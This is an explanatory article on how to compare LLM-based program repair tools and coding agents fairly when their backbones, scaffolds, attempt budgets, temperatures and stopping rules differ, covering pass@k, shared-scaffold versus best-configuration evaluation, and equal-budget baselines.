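# Comparing LLM-based repair and agent systems fairly when their sampling budgets, temperatures and stopping rules differ

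## How repair and agent systems use a model, and how they are scored

In automated program repair, a program writes the fix for a bug. Most new repair tools use a large language model to write the patch. Coding agents, which search a repository, run commands and edit files under a model's direction, do much the same job on a larger scale. Researchers test both on collections of real bugs. Defects4J contains more than 800 bugs from Java projects, and the tool receives the tests that expose each one. SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories, and the tool doesn't receive the tests that decide whether a patch counts. A system's score is the number or share of bugs it fixes, and papers and leaderboards rank systems by it.

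A repair or agent system consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a scaffold with its settings. The scaffold is a program that writes the prompts, runs tools and tests, and decides when to call the model again. A score measures the whole system. Anthropic likewise notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and model together.

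A model call is one request to the backbone. An attempt is one complete candidate patch or answer, which may take a single call or several dozen. The budget is the limit on the attempts, calls, tokens, money or time a system may use on one task.

### One bug in a repair loop

*Keep the Conversation Going* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) introduced ChatRepair, an early tool that returns test results to the model, and followed one Java bug through it. Its model, a version of GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but current tools still use the same feedback loop.

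The bug is in a function that determines the greatest subtype of union types. A test expects one special "no object" value and gets another. The scaffold replaces the faulty line with a marker, then sends the model the function, the removed line, the name of the failing test, the line where it failed and the error message. The model returns a new line, which checks whether the result is an instance of `NoObjectType`. The scaffold inserts this line and compiles the project, and the compiler reports that no such symbol exists.

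For the second call, the scaffold sends everything again, with the failed patch and the compiler's message added at the end. The model's new line checks for `UnionType` instead. It compiles, but the original test still fails, and the scaffold adds one short sentence saying so. On the third call, the model returns a line that uses `isNoType()`, and the whole test suite passes.

That third line is a plausible patch, meaning that it passes the tests available to the system, whether or not it is correct. Test suites leave cases unchecked, so repair researchers usually read the plausible patches by hand and count the correct ones separately. The two counts can differ widely. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports plausible patches for nearly the same number of Defects4J bugs with its own tool (365) and a rival, ReinFix (352), but correct fixes for 313 and 236 respectively.

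Systems built on this loop differ in three ways, and the first is the number of attempts. ChatRepair makes up to 200 for a bug that needs a change to one line or one continuous block, and up to 100 when the model has to rewrite a whole function. CausalRepair runs at most five conversations of three patches each, then asks for ten variants of a patch that passed, for a maximum of 25 patches. (Wu and colleagues call a whole conversation an "attempt"; here each patch counts as one.) An agent on SWE-bench often submits a single patch after a long series of calls, so its limit is a number of steps. This limit varies even between installations of the same scaffold. For mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope defaults to 250 steps, while AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide* uses 200 in its examples.

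Temperature, which controls how far a model's output may stray from its most probable wording, also differs between systems. ChatRepair and CausalRepair both use 1. The SWE-bench maintainers, who run every model in mini-SWE-agent for one of their rankings, set it to 0 where they could in release 1.x of the scaffold. From release 2.x on, they leave it unset, so each model uses its provider's default.

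The stopping rule is the condition that ends work on a task. ChatRepair has several. After three exchanges, the scaffold restarts the conversation from the first prompt. Once it finds a plausible patch, it stops searching for a fix and uses the remaining attempts to ask for alternatives, in case one of them is correct. The whole run has a five-hour limit. CausalRepair also moves on to variants after its first plausible patch, but stops after ten. Agents leave more of the decision to the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs until the model signals that the task is complete or the budget runs out.

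### What temperature does

A language model writes one token, a word or a fragment of one, at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with the temperature $T$ as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A small $T$ magnifies the differences between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, while a large $T$ shrinks them and spreads the probability more evenly. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, where by convention the system takes the token with the highest score.

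Suppose that a model has to fill in the comparison in a loop condition, and that only three tokens are in play:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | 2 | 0.665 | 0.993 |
| `<=` | 1 | 0.245 | 0.007 |
| `==` | 0 | 0.090 | 0.00005 |

If `<` is the right answer, the lower temperature is better because a single draw succeeds 99% of the time instead of 67%. If the right answer is `<=`, the model's second choice, ten independent draws include it at least once with probability 0.94 at $T = 1$, but only 0.065 at $T = 0.2$. The best temperature can therefore depend on how many attempts a system gets, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues found for an early code model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

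### pass@1 and pass@k

Because sampling is random, the same system can fix a bug on one run and miss it on the next, so the usual scores are probabilities. pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt solves a task, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Both are averaged over all tasks. For pass@k, the attempts must come from repeated sampling, meaning independent draws from the same prompt with no feedback between them.

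The choice of $k$ can change a score greatly. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

One could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts per task and checking whether any succeeded, but a result from so few draws swings widely from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$ of attempts per task, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each task

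$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. For example, if $c = 3$ of $n = 10$ attempts are correct and $k = 5$, there are $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways to pick five attempts, and $\binom{7}{5} = 21$ of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore $1 - 21/252 \approx 0.917$. For $k = 1$, the formula gives $1 - 7/10 = 0.3$, the plain success rate.

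Putting that 0.3 into $1 - (1-p)^k$ gives 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased downward. It is equivalent to drawing five times from the ten attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

The formula is valid only if $n$ counts whole, independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe an evaluation program that instead set $n$ to the number of unit tests in a single submission. It gave a "pass@5" of 0.976 to a submission that passed 4 of its 10 tests and a perfect 1.000 to one that passed 2 of 5, although neither had solved its task.

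pass@k also takes for granted that something can pick out the correct attempt. With a variant of Codex tuned on standalone functions, 100 attempts contained a correct one for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues had to choose one of the hundred without running the tests, and took the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, the rate was 44.5%. A single attempt managed 37.7%. For a repair tool this means that a high pass@k is worth most where good tests or a patient reviewer stand ready to sort the patches.

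### "Solved within five rounds"

Repair papers often report how many bugs a loop fixed within a given number of rounds. "Solved within five rounds" differs from pass@5, although the loop also tests up to five patches. Pass@5 describes five draws with the same chance of success, whereas in a loop the second prompt contains the first failure, so the chance can rise or fall from round to round.

Suppose the first patch for a bug is right with probability 0.3. At least one of five independent attempts is then right with probability 0.83. If a repair loop feeds error messages back to the model, and this raises the chance to 0.5 in each later round, the loop succeeds within five rounds with probability 0.96. If the failed patch instead leads the model to try variations on a bad idea, and the chance drops to 0.1, the loop succeeds with probability only 0.54. The backbone model's pass@1 is 0.3 in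 all these cases. The loop's success rates differ from it because the loop can call the model up to five times and use the tests between calls.

*Exploring the Potential of Conversational Test Suite Based Program Repair on SWE-bench* (2024) compares the two procedures. One run used six conversations of up to five requests each, with test failures reported back, and the other used thirty single requests without feedback. Both runs allowed at most thirty calls, but pass@k describes only the run without feedback. The conversations produced a patch that passed the available tests in 62% of cases, and one that also passed hidden tests in 47%.

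One can measure a proper pass@1 for a loop by treating the whole loop as a single attempt, restarting it from scratch several times and counting the successes. Many agent scores are of this kind, and the "1" does not show how much work each attempt involved. For example, *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists the result of RepairAgent, a tool-using agent, as pass@1, while Wu and colleagues, in their comparison on Defects4J, give the same agent a budget of 160 patches. The survey uses "pass@k" loosely, for any system that considers up to $k$ patches, with or without feedback, so a figure under that name may not come from repeated sampling.

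### Why a gap between two scores is hard to explain

A system's score depends on its backbone, scaffold, budget, temperature and stopping rule. If two systems differ in just one of these, the gap between their scores is due to that difference, apart from chance. Most disputes about fair comparison arise because the systems differ in backbone and also in budget, temperature or stopping rule, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

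Backbones A and B can each be run with a budget of 5 or 200 attempts, which gives four possible runs. Suppose a paper reports only two of them, in which A solved 60% of the tasks with 200 attempts and B solved 50% with 5. With 200 attempts, B might reach 75%, or it might stay near 50% because it can't fix the remaining bugs. The reported results are consistent with both outcomes, so B would have to be run with 200 attempts to tell which is right.

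Published repair systems are rarely evaluated under the same conditions. On Defects4J, Yang and colleagues found budgets ranging from 1 to 5,000 patches per bug. Their survey covers 66 systems, which make 2,145 possible pairs, but only 100 pairs share a benchmark label. In 32 of those, the benchmark variant and metric match closely enough for a limited comparison, and in 4 of the 32 the base model matches too. Only one pair also matches on the number of patches, whether the system is told where the bug is, and how strictly the patches are tested. That pair compares two ways of fine-tuning the same CodeLlama model. The matching criteria do not include temperature.

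Wu and colleagues re-ran seven rival tools on DeepSeek-V3, the model behind their own tool, CausalRepair, but left the rivals' other settings as the original papers had them. They conclude that any remaining gap is due to method alone. That is true only if "method" includes the stopping rule and the budget, which still ranged from 25 to 500 patches. The paper itself proposes something narrower, which is to show the model only the lines of test and source code relevant to the failure. A larger budget at least cannot explain CausalRepair's lead, since no rival had fewer than its 25 patches. The most telling comparison is with plain DeepSeek-V3, which also had 25 patches and fixed 157 bugs to CausalRepair's 313. But this comparison changes two things at once, because the plain version lacked both the selected lines and the feedback from failed tests.

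There are four main views on how to compare systems whose settings differ. The first is to run every system at identical settings, as the SWE-bench maintainers do when they put all models into one scaffold. The second is to let each system run at its own best settings, on the grounds that a temperature or prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The third is to give every system the same budget and let it choose how to use it. The fourth is to hold nothing equal but report cost beside accuracy. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard for a 500-task subset of the benchmark, combines the first and fourth. On 1 September 2026 its top three models, all run in mini-SWE-agent, were Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The table also lists the dollars, tokens and minutes each model used per task.

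## Identical settings for all, or each system at its own best

An evaluator who wants to rank backbone models can run them all in the same scaffold, changing only the model. A developer choosing a coding agent can instead run each agent as its maker ships it. Both methods are arguably fair, but they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### One scaffold for every backbone

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue for identical settings because small details of a scaffold can raise or lower a model's score. One of their examples is the parser, the part of a scaffold that reads the model's tool calls. If a model writes a JSON call with a stray comma, a strict parser rejects it while a lenient one repairs it and carries on, so the same output can fail in one scaffold and succeed in another. Similarly,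 when a long task outgrows the model's context window, some scaffolds drop the oldest messages and others summarise them, and a model that has lost an early clue may fail a task it could otherwise solve.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues propose testing models in the same agent setup, so that differences in setup aren't mistaken for differences between models. They would fix how the scaffold calls the model, the prompt text around the task, the memory format and the rules for reading tool calls, and would reset the environment to the same state each time. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They suggest smolagents, an open-source agent library, as the reference scaffold, and would number each version of the standard so that nobody compares scores across versions.

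Zhu, Sun and colleagues separate the question "which LLM contributes more under a fixed harness?" (harness means scaffold) from "which agent product performs best end-to-end?" Their framework addresses only the first, and they don't object to product makers continuing to tune everything. They reject using a commercial agent such as Claude Code or Codex as the shared scaffold. Testing a rival's model inside Claude Code, they say, would mainly show how well that model tolerates a stack designed for another company's model.

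Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, built a framework of this kind and moved seven benchmarks into it. Every backbone gets the same system prompt, tool-call format and error handling, a temperature of 0 and a limit of 20 steps, and the scaffold runs tool calls one at a time. Each benchmark keeps its own success criteria. In 23 task domains, the paper compares two models' scores in UniACE with their scores in the benchmark's original scaffold.

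The scores changed a lot in both directions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks, apparently because the original scaffold had often failed to parse its commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on simulated customer service for a shop. The two models switched order in 6 of the 23 domains, though a few of those gaps were only about a point. The biggest reversal was on the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, where GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% in UniACE.

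The order on a leaderboard can therefore depend on the scaffold, but the new order isn't necessarily right. GPT-4o is the later and generally stronger model, so a scaffold in which it scores 27 points below its predecessor may simply suit it badly. Zhu, Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. They are more careful than the position paper about what a shared scaffold achieves, writing that UniACE makes the scaffold's effects an explicit condition of the test but does not remove them.

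### Each system at its own best

The simplest argument for the opposite view is that people use whole products. Vats and Golev point out in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) that a developer choosing an agent for daily work cares about the cost of each solved task, the time it takes and the supervision it needs. A score for the model alone reveals none of these. Zhang, Wang and colleagues go further in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). They argue that people read the same score as a fact about a model, about progress on a benchmark or about an agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. They cite Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, which were 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The second figure is more useful to a developer who works in Claude Code.

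A product can contain more than one backbone. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some requests about biology or computer security, so Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports runs in which two older Claude models took over after a refusal. The combination scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, or 79.03% if the tasks on which an older model helped count as failures. The higher score reflects what a customer with the fallback switched on would get, while the lower one is closer to a score for Fable 5.1 itself.

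Safety evaluators also want to test each model at its best, but their reason is to find out what it could do in skilled hands. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, warned that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools can add, and that users of a widely available model will try many approaches. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) uses "elicitation" to mean changing a scaffold until the agent has its best chance of completing the tasks.

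METR used different settings for different models in its time-horizon tests, which estimate how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 ran with 8 million tokens in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. GPT-5 ran with 16 million in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose and rate each action. Preliminary runs suggested that each model did better in the scaffold it had, so using one scaffold for both would probably have held one of them back.

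The laboratories' own tables mostly follow this second view. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's document on Claude Fable 5, reports that the coding scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort and default sampling, and that rivals' figures are copied from their own publications. (Effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers.) Maximum effort isn't always best, however, as Fable 5 performed best at "high" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

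Some settings can't be made equal. All Things How notes that the Claude Opus 4.7 API rejects any temperature except the default. The same label can also stand for different things in different models, so setting two models to "max" can equalise the label without equalising what it stands for. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* reports such a difference between two generations of Claude on SWE-bench Pro.

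### Can a shared scaffold be neutral?

The main objection to identical settings is that somebody designed the shared scaffold, usually while testing it on particular models. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran into this in December 2025. HAL had tested models on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data, and had put every model into a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these results, before corrections to the grading:

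| Backbone | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Each column uses the same scaffold for every model, in line with the first view, yet Opus 4.1 comes first in one column and last in the other. The benchmark has only about 45 tasks, so gaps of a few points mean little, but Opus 4.5 gained 36 points, or about 16 tasks.

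The HAL team doesn't know the cause. The newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and may now hinder stronger ones. The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, but now thinks this may no longer hold. The result complicates the argument of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, who cite HAL's smolagents-based scaffold as evidence that a shared one is feasible, because CORE-Agent is also a smolagents scaffold.

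Training can also tie a model to a scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, in *DCAS* (2026), ran four fine-tuned open models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Each did worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained on, while the models they were fine-tuned from varied less. Two failed completely in Claude Code at first, because its fixed context limit conflicted with theirs. In *CoTrace* (2026), a fine-tuned model solved 24.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in a scaffold that its developers had adapted alongside it. Much of the difference came from runs that ended without a patch, which fell from 155 to 64.

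Scaffolds built by the makers of the leading commercial models mostly haven't beaten general ones, which suggests that such ties aren't strong in those models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as chance, and Codex beat Triframe with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR first worried that Claude Code had run short of tokens, but quadrupling the token budget barely changed its result.

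Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, made the same kind of comparison on 80 private programming tasks, testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds against a general one called deepagents. Anthropic's scaffold was 1.25 points behind deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's was 1.25 points ahead with GPT-5.5. The margins of error allow for real differences of several points in either direction. With Opus, Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9 points on repository tasks but led by nearly 24 on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed that pattern only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems.

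In the broadest test, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven backbones in Claude Code and two open scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each scaffold came first with two backbones, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on these tasks in its maker's scaffold, Claude Code, where it solved 36 or 37, than in mini-SWE-agent (37) or OpenCode (38). Liu and Han also ran four of the backbones on the rest of the benchmark, and these ranked in the same order in all three scaffolds.

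The size of the gaps was less stable. Qwen3.8-27B led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has more parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion at a time, by 8.5 points in Claude Code but only 3.5 in OpenCode. This is probably because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs ended on a reply that had been cut short, and all but one of those runs failed.

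The scaffold's maker therefore seems to matter less than whether some detail of the scaffold clashes with a particular model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, offers similar evidence. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 did better in Claude Code than in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Codex, although none of the three models comes from Anthropic or OpenAI.

This is fairly good news for the first view, because evaluators can look for clashes. They can check the failed runs for truncated replies, malformed tool calls and exhausted limits, and repeat the ranking in a second scaffold. UniACE's records already show one possible clash, since about 32% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 25% of DeepSeek-V3.2's ended at the step limit, against far fewer for the other two models in that comparison. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' weakness at finishing long tasks,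 but some of those runs might have succeeded with a higher limit, and evaluators would have to rerun them to find out.

### Unequal tuning

Running each system at its best is also hard to do fairly, because someone has to find the best settings, and the effort spent on each system is rarely equal and seldom reported. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The 54-point difference came from the work put into connecting the scaffold to the benchmark, so a reader who saw only the lower score would greatly underestimate the scaffold.

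Developers have the knowledge and the incentive to tune their own systems, but they use whatever settings or scores are available for rivals. In its 2025 results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google took other companies' SWE-bench Verified scores from those companies' reports and disclosed that the scaffolds differed. Google's own scaffold sampled several trajectories and re-scored them using the model's judgement. Other reports disclose less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) surveyed laboratories' safety tests and listed the number of attempts for some, such as 12 for hacking challenges, but "None mentioned" for others.

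In the CausalRepair comparison, the seven competing tools ran on DeepSeek-V3 with prompts and settings from papers that had used other models. Repair tools often transfer poorly from one backbone model to another, so the seven tools' scores might have been higher after a week of tuning.

Tuning can also inflate a score without improving the system. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the team will report a result about 2.3 points too high. A rival's score from a single run has no such upward bias. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* raises a related worry that adapting the scaffold to each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", meaning changes that improve results only on that test.

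The usual defence against scores inflated by a lucky choice of settings is to tune on one set of tasks and report on another. METR did this for DeepSeek-V3, using a development suite to work on the scaffold and 83 separate tasks for the final test. A fresh test set removes that inflation, but it doesn't correct for one system having been tuned for a month and another for an afternoon. To correct for that, evaluators would need to give each system the same tuning allowance, say twenty configurations on the same development tasks, and publish it.

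Defenders of product testing can reasonably reply that if a company has spent a year tuning its scaffold to its model, the customer benefits from that tuning, and equalising the effort would leave out part of the product. This holds as long as the tuning also helps on the customer's own work. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the team at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. The team wrote a benchmark from the vague requests that engineers actually type, including one task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix".

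The reply doesn't help a paper that claims its repair method is better than another, because the extra tuning could explain the result instead.

### Which question each view answers

Epoch AI advises using a standardised scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what frontier systems can do. This is roughly right, but both recommendations have limits.

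Testing backbones in a shared scaffold shows which does better in that scaffold, at those settings. As CORE-Bench shows, the ranking may not hold in another scaffold, so a claim about the backbones in general requires the same ranking in at least two scaffolds of different design. Running each system as its maker configured it shows which product does better on the tested tasks. It doesn't show whether the difference comes from the model, the scaffold or the tuning, though a buyer may not need to know.

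Many evaluators combine identical settings with model-specific ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes fixed temperatures unless a model's developer recommends another. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with its developer's recommended sampling settings and maximum reasoning, but used the same ReAct agent and token budgets for every model. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model correctly. Following the developer's advice on model settings and keeping everything else the same seems a sensible compromise for comparing backbones.

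Even so, the scores are of little use for comparison with results outside their own table. CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, while the Vals AI leaderboard later showed 96.4%. DeepSeek may have updated the model in between, but CAISI says its own scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget as likely reasons.

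Repair papers usually test which scaffold makes better use of a given model. The backbone therefore has to be the same for every system, while the scaffolds have to differ because they are what the paper is testing. Forcing the same prompt or number of rounds on all of them could severely handicap a method that depends on a different one. Researchers can instead equalise the tuning each tool receives on the new backbone and the budget it may use.

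## Giving every system the same budget

A repair tool that calls its model twenty times per bug will usually fix more bugs than a single call to the same model. Some of the extra fixes may come from the tool's method, but others would have come from any twenty calls. Supporters of equal budgets therefore compare the method with repeated sampling, in which the plain model makes as many independent attempts as the method's budget allows. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, count a reasoning strategy as effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget.

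The two budgets needn't match exactly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out what follows when they differ. If repeated sampling does as well as the method on the same budget or a smaller one, the method has brought no gain. If the method does better and repeated sampling had at least as large a budget, the method has shown a gain over that baseline, unless the difference is due to chance. If the method does better but had a larger budget, the comparison is undecided. Papers that compare a many-call system with a single call can at best reach this undecided result.

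### Repairing a program or writing a new one

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) applied the test to self-repair, in which a model debugs its own code. They used CodeLlama-13b-instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long out of date.

For each task, the model first writes $n_p$ independent programs, and the scaffold runs them on the task's unit tests. If one passes, work stops. Otherwise the model receives each failed program with its error message and writes an explanation of the fault and a corrected program, both in one response. It does this $n_{fr}$ times per failed program. The result is a "repair tree", with the task at the root, the first drafts as branches and the repairs as twigs. The number of programs in it is at most

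$$n_p + n_p n_{fr}$$

and the baseline gets the same number of independent drafts, without repair. For example, two drafts with ten repairs each make $2 + 2 \cdot 10 = 22$ programs, so the tree has to beat the plain model's pass@22.

Olausson and colleagues took their tasks from HumanEval, the 164 short problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex, and from APPS, a larger collection of programming puzzles. They drew 300 tasks at random from APPS (60 introductory, 180 interview-level and 60 competition-level). They set the temperature to 0.8 throughout.

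Growing new trees for every combination of $n_p$ and $n_{fr}$ would have taken too much compute, so they grew one very large tree per task, with 50 first drafts and 25 repairs for each failed draft, and froze it. For each combination, they drew 1,000 smaller trees at random from the large one and averaged the results. Reusing one tree can distort the estimates, so they kept the smaller trees well below its size, at no more than 25 drafts with ten repairs each.

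For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 drafts without repair. Two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 drafts without repair. The totals are nearly the same, so the difference came from how the system divided its budget between drafts and repairs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that with more first drafts, at least one is more likely to be close enough to a correct program for a repair to succeed.

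At its best setting, repair with GPT-4 gained 8% over the baseline on APPS. With GPT-3.5, it gained almost nothing on APPS as a whole, but up to 34% on the competition problems. At small budgets, repair brought little or no gain with any of the models.

Repair is the better use of a call only if fixing a failed program is more likely to succeed than writing a new one. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS tasks and 8.7% of the time on interview tasks. But new drafts also succeed more often on easy tasks, so a high success rate for repairs doesn't show that repair was the better choice. Repairs also succeeded more often when human programmers explained the faults. On 40 failed programs, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed with human explanations, compared with 33.3% with its own. The equal-budget results therefore apply to self-repair with these models' explanations,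 and a model that explains faults better could do well with the same method.

Counting programs favors repair because it ignores the tokens that a model spends on explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, measuring pass rate against the average number of tokens generated. In one version, the scaffold drew all the first drafts at once and then, if none passed, all the repairs at once. The main trends stayed the same. In another version, it tried one program at a time and stopped at the first success. The trends were still visible, but repair looked somewhat less useful, especially where the plain model already did well. This is probably because the plain model could now stop early too, whereas in the batched version only the repair tree could save calls after an early success.

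In this study the tests that guided the repairs also decided the score, so every plausible program counted as correct. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement*, made a similar comparison on Java bugs and checked the plausible patches by hand. They compared plain repeated sampling, ChatRepair and their own tool, TokenRepair, allowing each at most 50 patches per bug at temperature 1. TokenRepair looks for the tokens in a failed patch where the model was unsure and rewrites the patch from there. The table gives the number of correct fixes for each method on 154 Defects4J bugs.

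| Backbone | Repeated sampling | ChatRepair | TokenRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51 | 51 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 49 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 46 | 45 | 53 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 37 | 43 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5 | 43 | 39 | 54 |

On Defects4J, ChatRepair, which reports test failures back to the model, beat repeated sampling with only two of the five backbones, and on HumanEval-Java with only one. TokenRepair beat both methods in nine of the ten combinations of backbone and benchmark, but its scores are the best of six settings, chosen separately for each backbone on the same bugs. Choosing the best setting doesn't explain most of its wins on Defects4J, where even its worst setting beat both methods with four of the five backbones. On HumanEval-Java, the worst setting beat both with only two.

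### When there are no tests to run

A repair tool can generate fifty patches and use tests to select one. Maths questions usually have no tests, so the baseline needs another way to pick an answer. Wang and colleagues used chain-of-thought with self-consistency, in which the model independently reasons step by step to an answer several times and the scaffold returns the most frequent answer.

One study compared seven reasoning strategies with a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used its calls to generate 20 separate answers. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered and then read one another's answers, for three rounds and 18 calls. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again, produced ten answers and nine criticisms. Self-consistency generally beat both debate and Reflexion on four of the five datasets, and did about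 as well as they did on the fifth, HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The study used only 100 questions per dataset.

For the first six calls, debate and self-consistency are the same procedure, because no agent has read another's answer yet. From the second round on, debate gained noticeably less from each call. The agents' answers also became more alike with each round, so the group was more likely to settle on a shared mistake.

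With majority voting, a bigger budget can make the baseline worse. If a question has only one likely wrong answer, more votes help only when a single attempt is right more than half the time. With a success rate of 0.6, a majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 21 attempts about 83%. With a success rate of 0.4, the figures fall to 32% and 17%.

A cleverer method can therefore win on the same budget where repeated sampling stops improving. Wang and colleagues found such a case in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. They tested tree-of-thoughts, in which the model proposes partial solutions, rates them and extends the promising ones. With GPT-4, it beat every other method by a wide margin, even at the same budget. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell well behind self-consistency.

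A fair comparison also requires giving every system the same information about which answers are correct. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a large margin when its scaffold provided this information, and lost when GPT-4 judged the answers instead. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing strategies that receive this information only with others that do. In program repair, the repeated-sampling baseline should therefore be able to run the same tests as the repair tool.

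### More steps instead of a memory

Many web agents keep a memory of earlier tasks, which uses tokens that could have gone to the current task. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compares three such agents with a plain agent that has no memory. AWM writes general workflows from past runs, ASI turns past runs into Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores short lessons from successes and failures. The memory agents had ten steps per task and the plain agent had 15. The table gives success rates and tokens per task, averaged over three runs on 655 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites.

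| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (73.6k) | 32.7% (90.2k) | 42.1% (95.5k) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99.3k) | 27.0% (88.5k) | 38.0% (115.0k) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107.3k) | 29.0% (99.8k) | 40.2% (125.8k) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (82.6k) | 24.6% (81.0k) | 37.0% (101.9k) |

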